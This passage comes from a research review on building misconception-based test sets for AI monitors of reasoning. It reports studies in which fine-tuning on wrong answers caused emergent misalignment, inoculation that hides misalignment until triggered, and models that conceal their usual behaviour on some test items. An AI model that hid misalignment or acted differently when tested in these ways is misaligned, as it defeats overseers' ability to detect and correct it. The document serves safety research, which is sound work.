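Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The two random raters would have a kappa of about 0 even though they agree 85% of the time.

Broad categories also overlap. The false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) could belong to three of PRMBench's types, because it contradicts an established fact, applies a rule that holds elsewhere, and is stated with no sign of doubt. Other categories are too broad to help anyone decide which errors to plant. In Sun and colleagues' logic problems, annotators classed between 81% and 95% of errors as logical errors.

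A malrule is more specific. Experts may disagree about whether the cosine error is conceptual or logical, but they can easily check whether a line replaces θ with 180° − θ inside a cosine. But very specific categories may have only one or two examples each, as most of Eedi's misconceptions do.

Researchers could test a draft catalogue by having several experts label the same natural errors independently and calculating kappa for each category. They could then merge or drop any categories the experts can't agree on before spending money on planting errors.

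## What training on wrong answers does to a model

A language model can write planted errors faster and more cheaply than an expert. The third claim behind borrowing from distractor design is that researchers can get these errors without training a model to deceive. Whether that is true depends on how they get the errors, because training a model on wrong answers can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

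Betley and colleagues described this effect, emergent misalignment, in 2025, after training GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers usually measure the effect by asking open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and having another model judge the answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance. Asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

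Insecure code and bad car advice can both hurt people, so these models may have learned to be harmful in general. Wrong algebra hurts almost nobody, so one might expect it to be safe to train on.

### Five levels of wrongness

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested wrong answers with no harmful content, using questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The model they planned to train wrote wrong answers, then progressively worse ones. Another model rated how wrong each answer was from 1 to 10, and the researchers used these ratings to sort the answers into five levels.

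The table shows examples from a small Qwen model. The mathematics problem asks for 90% of a maximum reward, which is half of 240.

| Level | Mathematics (correct answer: 108) | Where is the Eiffel Tower? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, after correct working | Madrid |
| 3 | 324, after replacing "half" with "three times" | London |
| 5 | 240, after several contradictory steps | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

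The levels are rough, since Madrid and London seem equally wrong. The researchers set the boundaries to keep the smallest group as large as possible, so the levels don't correspond to particular kinds of error.

They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The trend was the same in the other three subjects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, so the training had not simply damaged the model.

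A solution with one substantially wrong step scores 3 or 4 under the mathematics rating guide. Expanding 5(2x + 3) to 10x + 3 is such an error, so solutions built from misconceptions would probably fall into the milder levels. Even so, a 4% rate of misaligned answers would be serious in a model that people use.

### What the model still represents as true

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the increase to what they call the model's beliefs, which they measure in two ways. They give the model a multiple-choice question with the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, and record how much probability it gives to each option. They also use a probe on the model's activations to score how true the model represents a statement to be.

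Before training, both measures ranked the wrong answers by how wrong they were. The less probability the model gave to a set of wrong answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. In every subject, this correlation was stronger than 0.8 on one set of test questions and stronger than 0.7 on another.

After training, the measures no longer agreed. The model's answers to open questions were about as wrong as those it had trained on, but it still favoured the true answer in multiple-choice questions. The probe had become worse at separating true answers from the kind of wrong answers used in training. The researchers call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment. On this account, the trained model resembles a liar more than a pupil with a misconception, because it asserts what it still represents as false.

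The multiple-choice results fit this account better than the probe results do, because the probe should still detect it if the model clearly represented its answers as false. The correlations also can't separate disbelief from wrongness, because the answers the model disbelieved most were also the most absurd. Training a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in the Gulf of Mexico may simply have taught it to be outrageous.

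### One false fact in two framings

A second experiment kept the falsehood the same and changed how the model learned it. The researchers chose 12 facts that the untrained model clearly represented as true, such as the United Kingdom's vote to leave the European Union. For each fact, they made two sets of training answers that asserted the opposite.

For the "instructed-false" set, the researchers prompted the model to answer incorrectly and never admit it. For the "immersive-false" set, they prompted it with a description of a world in which the false claim was true. They then removed the prompts, so both sets contained only ordinary questions and false answers.

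After training, they used the probe to measure how much belief in the true fact survived:

$$b=\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}}-\bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

The numerator is the average score of true statements about the fact minus the average score of false ones. Dividing by σ, the spread of scores on unrelated prompts, makes the results comparable across facts. A large value means the model still represents the true version as true, and a negative value means the false version has replaced it.

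With instructed-false answers, the correlation between surviving belief and misalignment was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on the other. Immersive-false answers caused less misalignment than instructed-false answers on 11 of the 12 facts, and most of the models trained on them had negative values of b. The difference between the two framings was large for some facts, including one about Pluto, and almost zero for others.

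This is better evidence for the belief account than the five levels are, but a prompt to answer incorrectly may affect the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the model could learn from the tone. Surviving belief also can't fully explain the misalignment, because immersive-false answers caused less of it even at the same value of b.

The safer framing would be of little use for producing flawed mathematics, because it works by getting the model to treat the falsehood as true. A model that treated 10x + 3 as the correct expansion of 5(2x + 3) would be bad at algebra.

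### Why content filters miss the difference

Content filters are designed to detect harmful text, so they can miss false but harmless claims, such as that Britain stayed in the European Union. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false-fact set the researchers screened, and GPT-4o, prompted to judge harm, flagged at most 1.25%. On sets of bad medical and financial advice, the two flagged between 76% and 99% of the answers.

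A classifier that only counted words could tell the two framings apart 89% of the time. But it relied on wording specific to each fact, and its accuracy fell to 60% on a fact it had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also tried persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. Both false sets scored higher than true ones on several of these traits, so the method detected falsehood. But the two framings had similar scores, and sycophancy was the only trait on which they differed for every fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from the instruction to assert the claim.

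The framings differed in how the model represented the fact after training. A developer who screens only the text before training cannot reliably detect this difference.

### Subtle and obvious errors

A study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI seems to suggest the opposite. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer misaligned it, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect.

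Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers to the test questions, and the graders counted absurd answers as incoherent, not misaligned.

The two studies need not conflict, because an error that is subtle to a reader may be easy for the model to detect. GPT-4o wrote the subtle errors on request, so it could probably identify many of them as wrong. If so, the subtle and obvious wrong answers may have conflicted about equally with what it had already learned. OpenAI did not measure this, but researchers could check by giving a similar model both kinds of answer in a multiple-choice test before training.

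OpenAI's own explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and further training on bad advice may strengthen the characters who would give it. The researchers found an internal feature that responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity misaligned the original GPT-4o, and reducing it made misaligned models behave better. These interventions are stronger evidence of a cause than the correlations in *Knowingly Wrong*. Both explanations could be right, since the characters that training strengthens may include one who knowingly says false things.

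Either way, errors that are hard for a monitor to spot can still be dangerous to train a writer on.

### Misalignment without false claims

Training without false assertions can also cause emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found some misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training it to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Position* (2026) reports that after training on two sets of harmless preferences, 4.5% and 5.9% of a model's coherent answers were misaligned. A preference can't be false, so the belief account doesn't obviously explain these cases.

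Training on people's sincere mistakes has given mixed results. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several sets of human writing, including wrong mathematics solutions. After they excluded versions of the model that had become incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. This counts against the belief account if GPT-4o could tell that the solutions were wrong. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found broad misalignment after training on people's answers to chemistry questions from a website. The most downvoted answers had a larger effect, but the most upvoted ones also caused misalignment, so errors can't be the whole cause.

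The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of performance on the intended task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that reported rates depend on the data, the model and the training setup. The rise from 4% to over 60% is therefore more useful as a comparison within one experiment than as a forecast for other models.

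### One misconception or ten

Liu and colleagues used documented student misconceptions, which the earlier studies did not use. One example is the rule that turns 5(2x + 3) into 10x + 3. Their library, MalAlgoLib, contains 20 algebra misconceptions written as programs and generates correct and faulty solutions to 16 types of equation. They used it to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which had already learned to solve at least 90% of the problems correctly.

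As a model trained on a single misconception got better at reproducing it, the model got worse at solving equations, including types to which the faulty rule doesn't apply. Adding correct examples to the training data largely fixed this for most misconceptions, sometimes with only a quarter as many correct examples as faulty ones.

Training on ten misconceptions together did not have this drawback. With 100 to 800 examples of each, the models learned to reproduce the errors, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on many kinds of error helps a model distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect. Alternatively, a model that has learned ten wrong ways to solve an equation may need a cue in the prompt to select one, which would keep the errors out of its answers when it is asked for correct solutions.

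The models needed training examples with worked steps to reproduce the misconceptions reliably. When trained only on final answers, they did so less than 30% of the time, however many examples they had. A bank of distractors without worked solutions would therefore be poor material for training a model to write errors.

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy but not misalignment, and high accuracy is little evidence against misalignment. A model that solves 98% of equations correctly can still produce the right answer even when it incorrectly writes 10x + 3 = 35. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues associate this combination of retained accuracy and false statements with misalignment, although their training examples contained no request for an error. Running the usual misalignment questions on the ten-misconception models would show whether including such a request changes the result.

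### The student data paradox

An earlier study found that training a model to imitate students can make it less truthful. Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024), in *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, used 648 student-tutor dialogues about college biology. They trained some models to write the tutor's replies and others to write the student's, which mixed correct statements with misconceptions. In a third version, they enclosed every student reply in special markers to signal that it might be wrong.

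The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on three tests. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with a common falsehood, ARC covers school science, and MMLU covers general knowledge.

| Model | TruthfulQA | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 53.2% | 51.0% |
| Trained on tutor replies | 52.3% | 52.1% | 51.3% |
| Trained on student replies | 36.9% | 40.6% | 50.8% |
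| Trained on marked student replies | 44.8% | 45.5% | 51.5% |

Sonkar and colleagues call this the student data paradox, because the data that helps a tutoring system understand students also makes it less reliable. The markers recovered about 60% of the loss on TruthfulQA and 40% on ARC.

General knowledge barely changed, so the model may have kept much of what it knew and become more willing to give false answers. The study predates the discovery of emergent misalignment and did not test for it. Betley and colleagues later reported lower TruthfulQA scores in misaligned models too, but a lower score alone doesn't show that a model has become malicious.

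### Inoculation prompting

The markers resemble a later technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues tested this by training a model on Spanish answers written in capitals. When the training examples included an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

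An instruction that described the assistant as malicious similarly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes. For flawed reasoning, the obvious instruction would be to ask for a flawed solution. This would also make the training examples more honest, because a user who asked for an error would not be deceived by it.

However, inoculation can hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers with an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly. When the same instruction was present during testing, 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call inoculation against misalignment from false information unexplored,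 but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues had already tested it.

It seems to help to include the writer's reasoning, which can explain that the user wants a wrong answer. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. Some of this drop had another cause, because the rate still fell to 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same training answers.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that users had requested as teaching material, which is similar to requesting flawed solutions to train a monitor. The models seemed aligned on the usual questions, but when the prompt resembled the training examples, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers and 0.3% of GPT-4o's were misaligned.

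Diluting bad data with good data can also hide the effect. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation passed the standard test but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when told to use a code-like format. Training on good data afterward worked better. A version trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers in that format only 0.41% of the time.

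*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) similarly concludes that inoculation makes a behaviour less common by default but still possible to elicit. This is a particular problem for a model that writes errors, because its developers would prompt it with the request for errors, and misalignment is most likely to appear when that request is present. They could limit the risk by using the model only to write errors.

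### Ways of getting flawed solutions

The methods for producing flawed solutions differ in whether they train a model to assert errors.

| Method | Does it train a model to assert errors? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A program applies a malrule, as in MalruleLib | No | Covers few kinds of error |
| Experts edit correct solutions | No | Slow and expensive |
| Researchers collect models' natural errors | No | Someone has to locate each error |
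| Researchers prompt an ordinary model for errors | No | The model may make the wrong error or none |
| Researchers fine-tune a model to write errors | Yes | Possible misalignment and lower accuracy |

Prompting a model for wrong answers is one of the safer methods because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Knowingly Wrong*, an ordinary model wrote false answers on request, and misalignment appeared only after the researchers removed the request and trained on the answers. Rewarding a model for convincing wrong solutions is probably the riskiest method because it trains the model to mislead. OpenAI found that rewarding answers just for being wrong was enough to cause misalignment.

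The first four methods are safe only for producing the data, because a developer could later train a model to write the same solutions.

### Training a model to label errors

A monitor is trained to give false steps low scores and to critique them. These outputs are accurate, so on the belief account this training should be much safer than training a model to write the false steps. There seems to be no published test of whether training a monitor this way causes misalignment.

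The closest evidence comes from a study of warnings, which shows how labelling bad examples can fail. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on insecure code with warnings not to use it. The model then produced insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before training. Every output from the model trained with warnings also included the warning. The model had learned to write a warning followed by insecure code because its training rewarded it for predicting both.

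The study tested one small model and measured copying rather than broad misalignment. But *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure with facts. Models trained on documents that flagged a claim as false came to represent it as true.

In both studies, the models trained on the false material as well as the label. A developer can avoid this by giving the monitor the flawed solution as input and training it only to produce the verdict. Wu and colleagues similarly masked planted errors out of the loss.

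A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same flawed solutions, one to write them and the other to identify the first false step. Researchers could then ask both copies the standard misalignment questions, with and without cues from the training data. Critics would be the most important monitors to test, because they write text. A process reward model that outputs only scores can't give harmful advice, though its scores could still be wrong.

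## A misconception-based test set for monitors, worked through

A developer can build a test set for monitors by having a program apply the faulty rules, without training any model to assert errors. The example design below starts from the equation 5(2x + 3) = 35. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are invented except where they come from a named study.

### Collecting errors and finding the rules

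The developer first chooses a small language model as the reasoner, because a frontier model would hardly ever get equations with brackets wrong. The model solves 2,000 of these equations. Two people independently mark the first false step in every solution with a wrong answer and in a random sample of those with right answers.

The developer then looks for rules that explain several errors. If the reasoner writes 10x + 3 = 35, it may be multiplying only the first term in the bracket. That rule predicts that 4(3x + 2) = 44 will become 12x + 2 = 44, giving x = 3.5 instead of 3. If the reasoner does this on most new equations of the same form, the rule describes its behaviour well. If it usually gets them right, the original error was probably a slip.

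Suppose the annotators find 200 flawed solutions, and twelve rules explain 150 of them. The other 50 stay in the set as unsorted natural errors, because without them the set would contain only errors that are easy to describe.

### Planting an error and writing its clean twin

The program plants an error by taking one of the reasoner's correct solutions, applying one rule at one step and recomputing everything after it. In the running equation, 10x + 15 = 35 becomes 10x + 3 = 35, followed by 10x = 32 and x = 3.2. The program also has to change the surrounding words to match. If the solution still contained "five times three is fifteen", a monitor could spot the contradiction without checking the algebra.

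The original correct solution serves as the clean twin, with the same style and opening as the flawed version. The test set should include some equations where the faulty rule still gives the right answer, such as 5(2x + 3) = 5(x + 3), so that checking the answer isn't enough to reveal the flaw.

A person who hasn't seen the program's record then marks the first false step. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, has a useful rule for later steps. A step counts as a propagated error if it relies on an earlier false claim, and as correct if it retracts or abandons that claim. Under this rule, 10x = 32 is a propagated error.

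Next, the developer trains a simple classifier to tell 150 planted errors from the 150 natural ones, using only features such as length and common words. Both groups need the same mix of rules, or the classifier could succeed by recognising the mix. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, with chance variation of about six percentage points either way. An accuracy of 65% would mean the planting had left traces. The developer should also train a second classifier to tell the flawed solutions from their clean twins.

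### Ten monitors take the test

In the pilot, ten monitors read each flawed solution and each clean twin in separate sessions. A monitor counts as catching a flaw only if it names the first false step, because a bare verdict of "sound" or "flawed" is easier to get right by luck. In *EduArt* (2026), a test of language models' knowledge of art history, true/false questions had a mean discrimination of 0.25, compared with 0.61 for one type of multiple-choice question.

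The developer ranks the monitors by balanced accuracy and splits them into the stronger five and the weaker five. The ranking leaves out the flaw under study, so that flaw can't affect which group a monitor falls into. Discrimination is again the share of the stronger group that catches the flaw minus the share of the weaker group that does.

| Flaw | Caught: stronger five | Caught: weaker five | Discrimination | False alarms on twin: stronger, weaker |
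|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50 − 5(2x + 3) = 15 becomes 50 − 10x + 15 = 15 | 5 | 2 | +0.6 | 0, 1 |
| B: 5(2x + 3) = 35 becomes 10x + 3 = 35 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| C: 5(2x + 3) = 35 becomes 2x + 3 = 7 | 1 | 3 | −0.4 | 0, 0 |
| D: x(2x + 3) = 7x becomes 2x + 3 = 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

In flaw A, the reasoner drops the minus sign on the second term. The developer keeps this flaw because it separates the stronger monitors from the weaker ones well. One of the two weaker monitors that caught it also flagged the correct −15 in the clean twin, so it may be reacting to any minus sign in front of a bracket. If a monitor has to judge both versions correctly, 5 stronger monitors and 1 weaker one succeed, and the discrimination rises to 0.8.

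Every monitor catches flaw B, so it can't show which monitors are better. One or two such flaws are worth keeping as a basic check, but fifty would raise every monitor's score by the same amount.

Flaw C is a natural error with a wrong label. The reasoner correctly divided both sides by 5 to get 2x + 3 = 7, then added 3 instead of subtracting it and got 2x = 10. The annotators saw the 5 disappear and marked 2x + 3 = 7 as the first false step. Four of the stronger monitors flagged 2x = 10, and the scoring counted them as wrong.

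Suppose one weaker monitor named it too. Correcting the label then changes the counts to 4 and 1, a discrimination of 0.6, without rerunning the monitors on the flawed solution. But the clean twin needs to be replaced with one that keeps 2x + 3 = 7 and continues correctly to x = 2. Monitors that still flag dividing by 5 will raise a false alarm.

Research on ordinary benchmarks supports checking labels in this way. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for questions on which models' results were inconsistent with their results on other questions. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and found real faults in up to 84% of them. Some faults were in the scoring, as when a program marked "$7.00" wrong because the answer key had "$7". A program that scores critiques could similarly reject a correct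 description of an error.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for questions that more capable models were more likely to get "wrong". Of the 200 questions that best fitted this pattern, 95% had wrong labels, although another language model made most of the judgements behind that figure. Some labels were wrong because of the automatic assumption that an answer with a planted error must be the worse of two.

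Results from ten monitors can suggest which labels to check, but they can't measure discrimination precisely. If the seven monitors that caught A had been chosen at random from the ten, they would have included all five stronger monitors one time in twelve. By chance, a split at least as lopsided as C's would occur about one time in four. Rechecking C's label is reasonable even on such weak evidence because it takes only minutes, but discarding a flaw would be harder to justify.

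The developer can't skip the pilot by asking a model to predict its results. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested 42 models on reading questions and found that their direct predictions of how well a question separates stronger from weaker students were unreliable.

### The flaw that every monitor misses

In flaw D, the reasoner divides both sides by x, which is invalid if x is 0. It finds x = 2 but misses the other solution, x = 0. No monitor flags the error, so D's discrimination is zero, the same as B's. A developer who kept only flaws with high discrimination would discard both, even though B is harmless with these monitors and D goes undetected.

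A better measure for safety is the number of errors that get through. Suppose that in 1,000 solutions the reasoner makes error A 10 times, B 20 times and D 5 times. The average monitor misses 30% of A, none of B and all of D, so it lets through three A errors, no B errors and five D errors. D is the rarest of the three errors but accounts for five of the eight that get through. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) proposes a similar measure for safety-critical questions, which multiplies the chance of missing a violation by the harm it would cause, but does not test it.

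Before keeping D, the developer has to prove that it is an error, because a monitor that accepts correct reasoning will be marked wrong if that reasoning was labeled as flawed. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied 1,892 photographs on which all 66 image classifiers in a panel were marked wrong. Of those with a clear human verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11% of the whole collection. Written reasoning can be mislabeled too, though the rate could be very different. The proof for D is easy, because substituting x = 0 makes both sides of the original equation 0, so x = 0 is a solution.

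Standard statistical practice can remove such flaws before anyone looks at them. Items on which every test taker does the same provide no information for estimating discrimination, so researchers usually drop them. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 questions on which the models all agreed. Most were questions that every model got right, but they separately examined those that every model got wrong, as possible labelling errors. A developer testing monitors should also set aside the items that every monitor gets wrong, review them, and report the confirmed flaws as a separate score.

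### Item response theory and the number of monitors

Item response theory (IRT) is the family of models to which Bock's nominal response model belongs. It estimates the ability of the test takers and the properties of the items together. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that monitor m catches flaw j is

$$P_{mj}=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-b_j)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the monitor's ability, $b_j$ is the flaw's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination. If $a_j$ is 2, a monitor one unit above the flaw's difficulty catches it 88% of the time, and one a unit below catches it 12% of the time. The method can compare monitors that have judged different flaws, which a count of catches can't do fairly. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) already applies IRT to models that check work, treating language models that grade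 students' answers as the test takers.

Stable estimates need far more than ten monitors. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites the usual advice of at least 200 test takers for the two-parameter model. With 15 language models, the paper's two-parameter fit did not converge, but a simpler version without separate discriminations did.

Even about a hundred models may be too few without extra precautions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They split the models in half and picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another.

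One cause is items that happen to split the models perfectly, with every model above some ability passing and every model below it failing. The estimated discrimination of such an item grows without limit, because a steeper curve always fits better. With ten monitors, this would happen for any flaw that all of the stronger five and none of the weaker five catch. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, and the share of discrimination retained rose to 68% and 76%.

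Finding bad labels takes fewer models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. Their method uses simple correlations and only has to rank suspicious questions near the top.

Querying one monitor repeatedly can't replace testing more monitors. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries reduce the noise in one model's results but don't add an independent test taker. In their simulations, the error in an item's estimated properties fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error required four times as many models.

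Probabilities carry more information than yes-or-no answers. In simulations that began with 100 models giving yes-or-no answers, adding 50 models that gave probabilities improved the estimates slightly more than adding another 100 that gave yes-or-no answers. The step scores from process reward models might offer the same advantage. But the simulations assumed that the probabilities matched how often a model would be right, and a monitor's scores may not match how often it is right.

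IRT can also identify monitors that behave oddly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to act with extra caution on only some test items, as a model might do to hide its usual behaviour. A statistic for detecting improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, caught at least 80% of these cases and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. A monitor that caught D but missed B would be suspect for the same reason.

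### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Ten monitors provide less evidence than the number suggests if they tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula for the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

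Choosing monitors from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among three frontier models from three companies. Mixing strong and weak models worked better, with five small open models added to six frontier models raising the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The formula describes how precisely a panel measures an average error rate, so it is only a rough guide to how precisely the panel measures discrimination. Still, it suggests that ten similar monitors missing D could amount to two or three independent misses, and that a monitor trained differently might catch it.

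Splitting the monitors into two groups can also hide differences between them. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models whose totals differed by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. On another task, the questions fell into two groups according to whether the right answer was "Yes" or "No", apparently because some models do better when a particular answer is correct. In the same way, a monitor inclined to call solutions flawed would do well on flawed solutions and badly on clean ones, which is a good reason to report catches and false alarms separately.

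### Revising the set and holding out rules

After the pilot, the developer corrects C, removes most of the flaws like B and puts D in its own group. Any reworded flaw needs another pilot. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that the difficulty of questions stayed fairly stable across languages, but their discrimination was much less stable. Rewording a solution in the same language is a smaller change, but it could have a similar effect.

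If the developer also trains a monitor on such flaws, the final test has to contain rules the monitor has never seen. A monitor trained on 5(2x + 3) = 35 could recognise the same mistake in 4(3x + 2) = 44, so changing only the numbers isn't enough. Suppose the developer has repeated the collection with three more reasoners and has twelve rules in all. The developer could use eight rules and three reasoners for training, and keep the other four rules and the fourth reasoner for the test.

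This gives four scores:

| | Familiar reasoners | New reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar rules** | Can the monitor find what it was taught? | Does it depend on the reasoners' style? |
| **New rules** | Does it know only a list of mistakes? | Can it handle both changes together? |

A fifth score should cover the new reasoner's unsorted natural errors. Wu and colleagues' models recognised most planted errors but far fewer natural ones, so this score is probably the best guide to how the monitor will perform in use. The final test should exclude the monitors in the pilot panel, because the developer chose the flaws partly based on those monitors' results.

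### Test sets and training data need different statistics

Discrimination is useful for choosing test items because a test has to compare monitors. It is a poor guide to a flaw's value for training, because training changes only one monitor. To choose flaws for training, the developer needs to know how often the reasoner makes the error, how often that monitor misses it, and whether the label is right. Training on B would help a new monitor that still missed it, and training on D would help any of the ten. But once a monitor has trained on D's rule, its score on D no longer shows whether it can find unfamiliar errors.

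The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) suggests that highly discriminating items may point to better directions for training, but adds that researchers rarely use IRT for anything except evaluation. Some monitors can already detect a flaw such as A, so a weaker monitor may be able to learn to detect it. No study described here has tested whether choosing training examples by how well they discriminate between monitors works better than choosing the errors the monitor misses most.

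Training data can also tolerate less certain labels than test data can. Land and Bikel argue that ambiguous examples may be usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test questions because each label is treated as the truth. Noise averages out only if the labeling mistakes are random. If annotators marked every division by 5 as an error, as they did in C, the monitor would learn to reject a sound method.

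### How the set ages

A test set for monitors becomes less useful as the monitors improve, because flaws like A turn into flaws like B. This can happen quickly with ordinary benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, was designed to be harder than its predecessor, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined 1,000 of its questions and found that a substantial share were already very easy for 72 models released after June 2024. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) compared benchmarks and found that age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of whether a benchmark could still tell the best models apart.

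The set also becomes outdated as reasoners improve, and item statistics don't show it. A newer reasoner might never lose the minus sign in A, yet A would still separate strong monitors from weak ones. The developer has to collect solutions from each new reasoner and count how often each rule still appears. Truong and colleagues recommend updating the panel of models every three months, and the developer could recount the errors at the same time.

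Replacing old flaws takes more work as errors become rarer. If a reasoner makes an error once in 1,000 solutions, the developer needs about 30,000 solutions to find 30 examples, along with a reliable way to identify the flawed ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that writing hard new questions takes people who can work near the limit of human ability in the subject. Each new version should keep some flaws from the previous one, so that IRT can put old and new monitors on the same scale. Without shared flaws, a fall in scores could mean either that the monitors had got worse or that the new flaws were harder.
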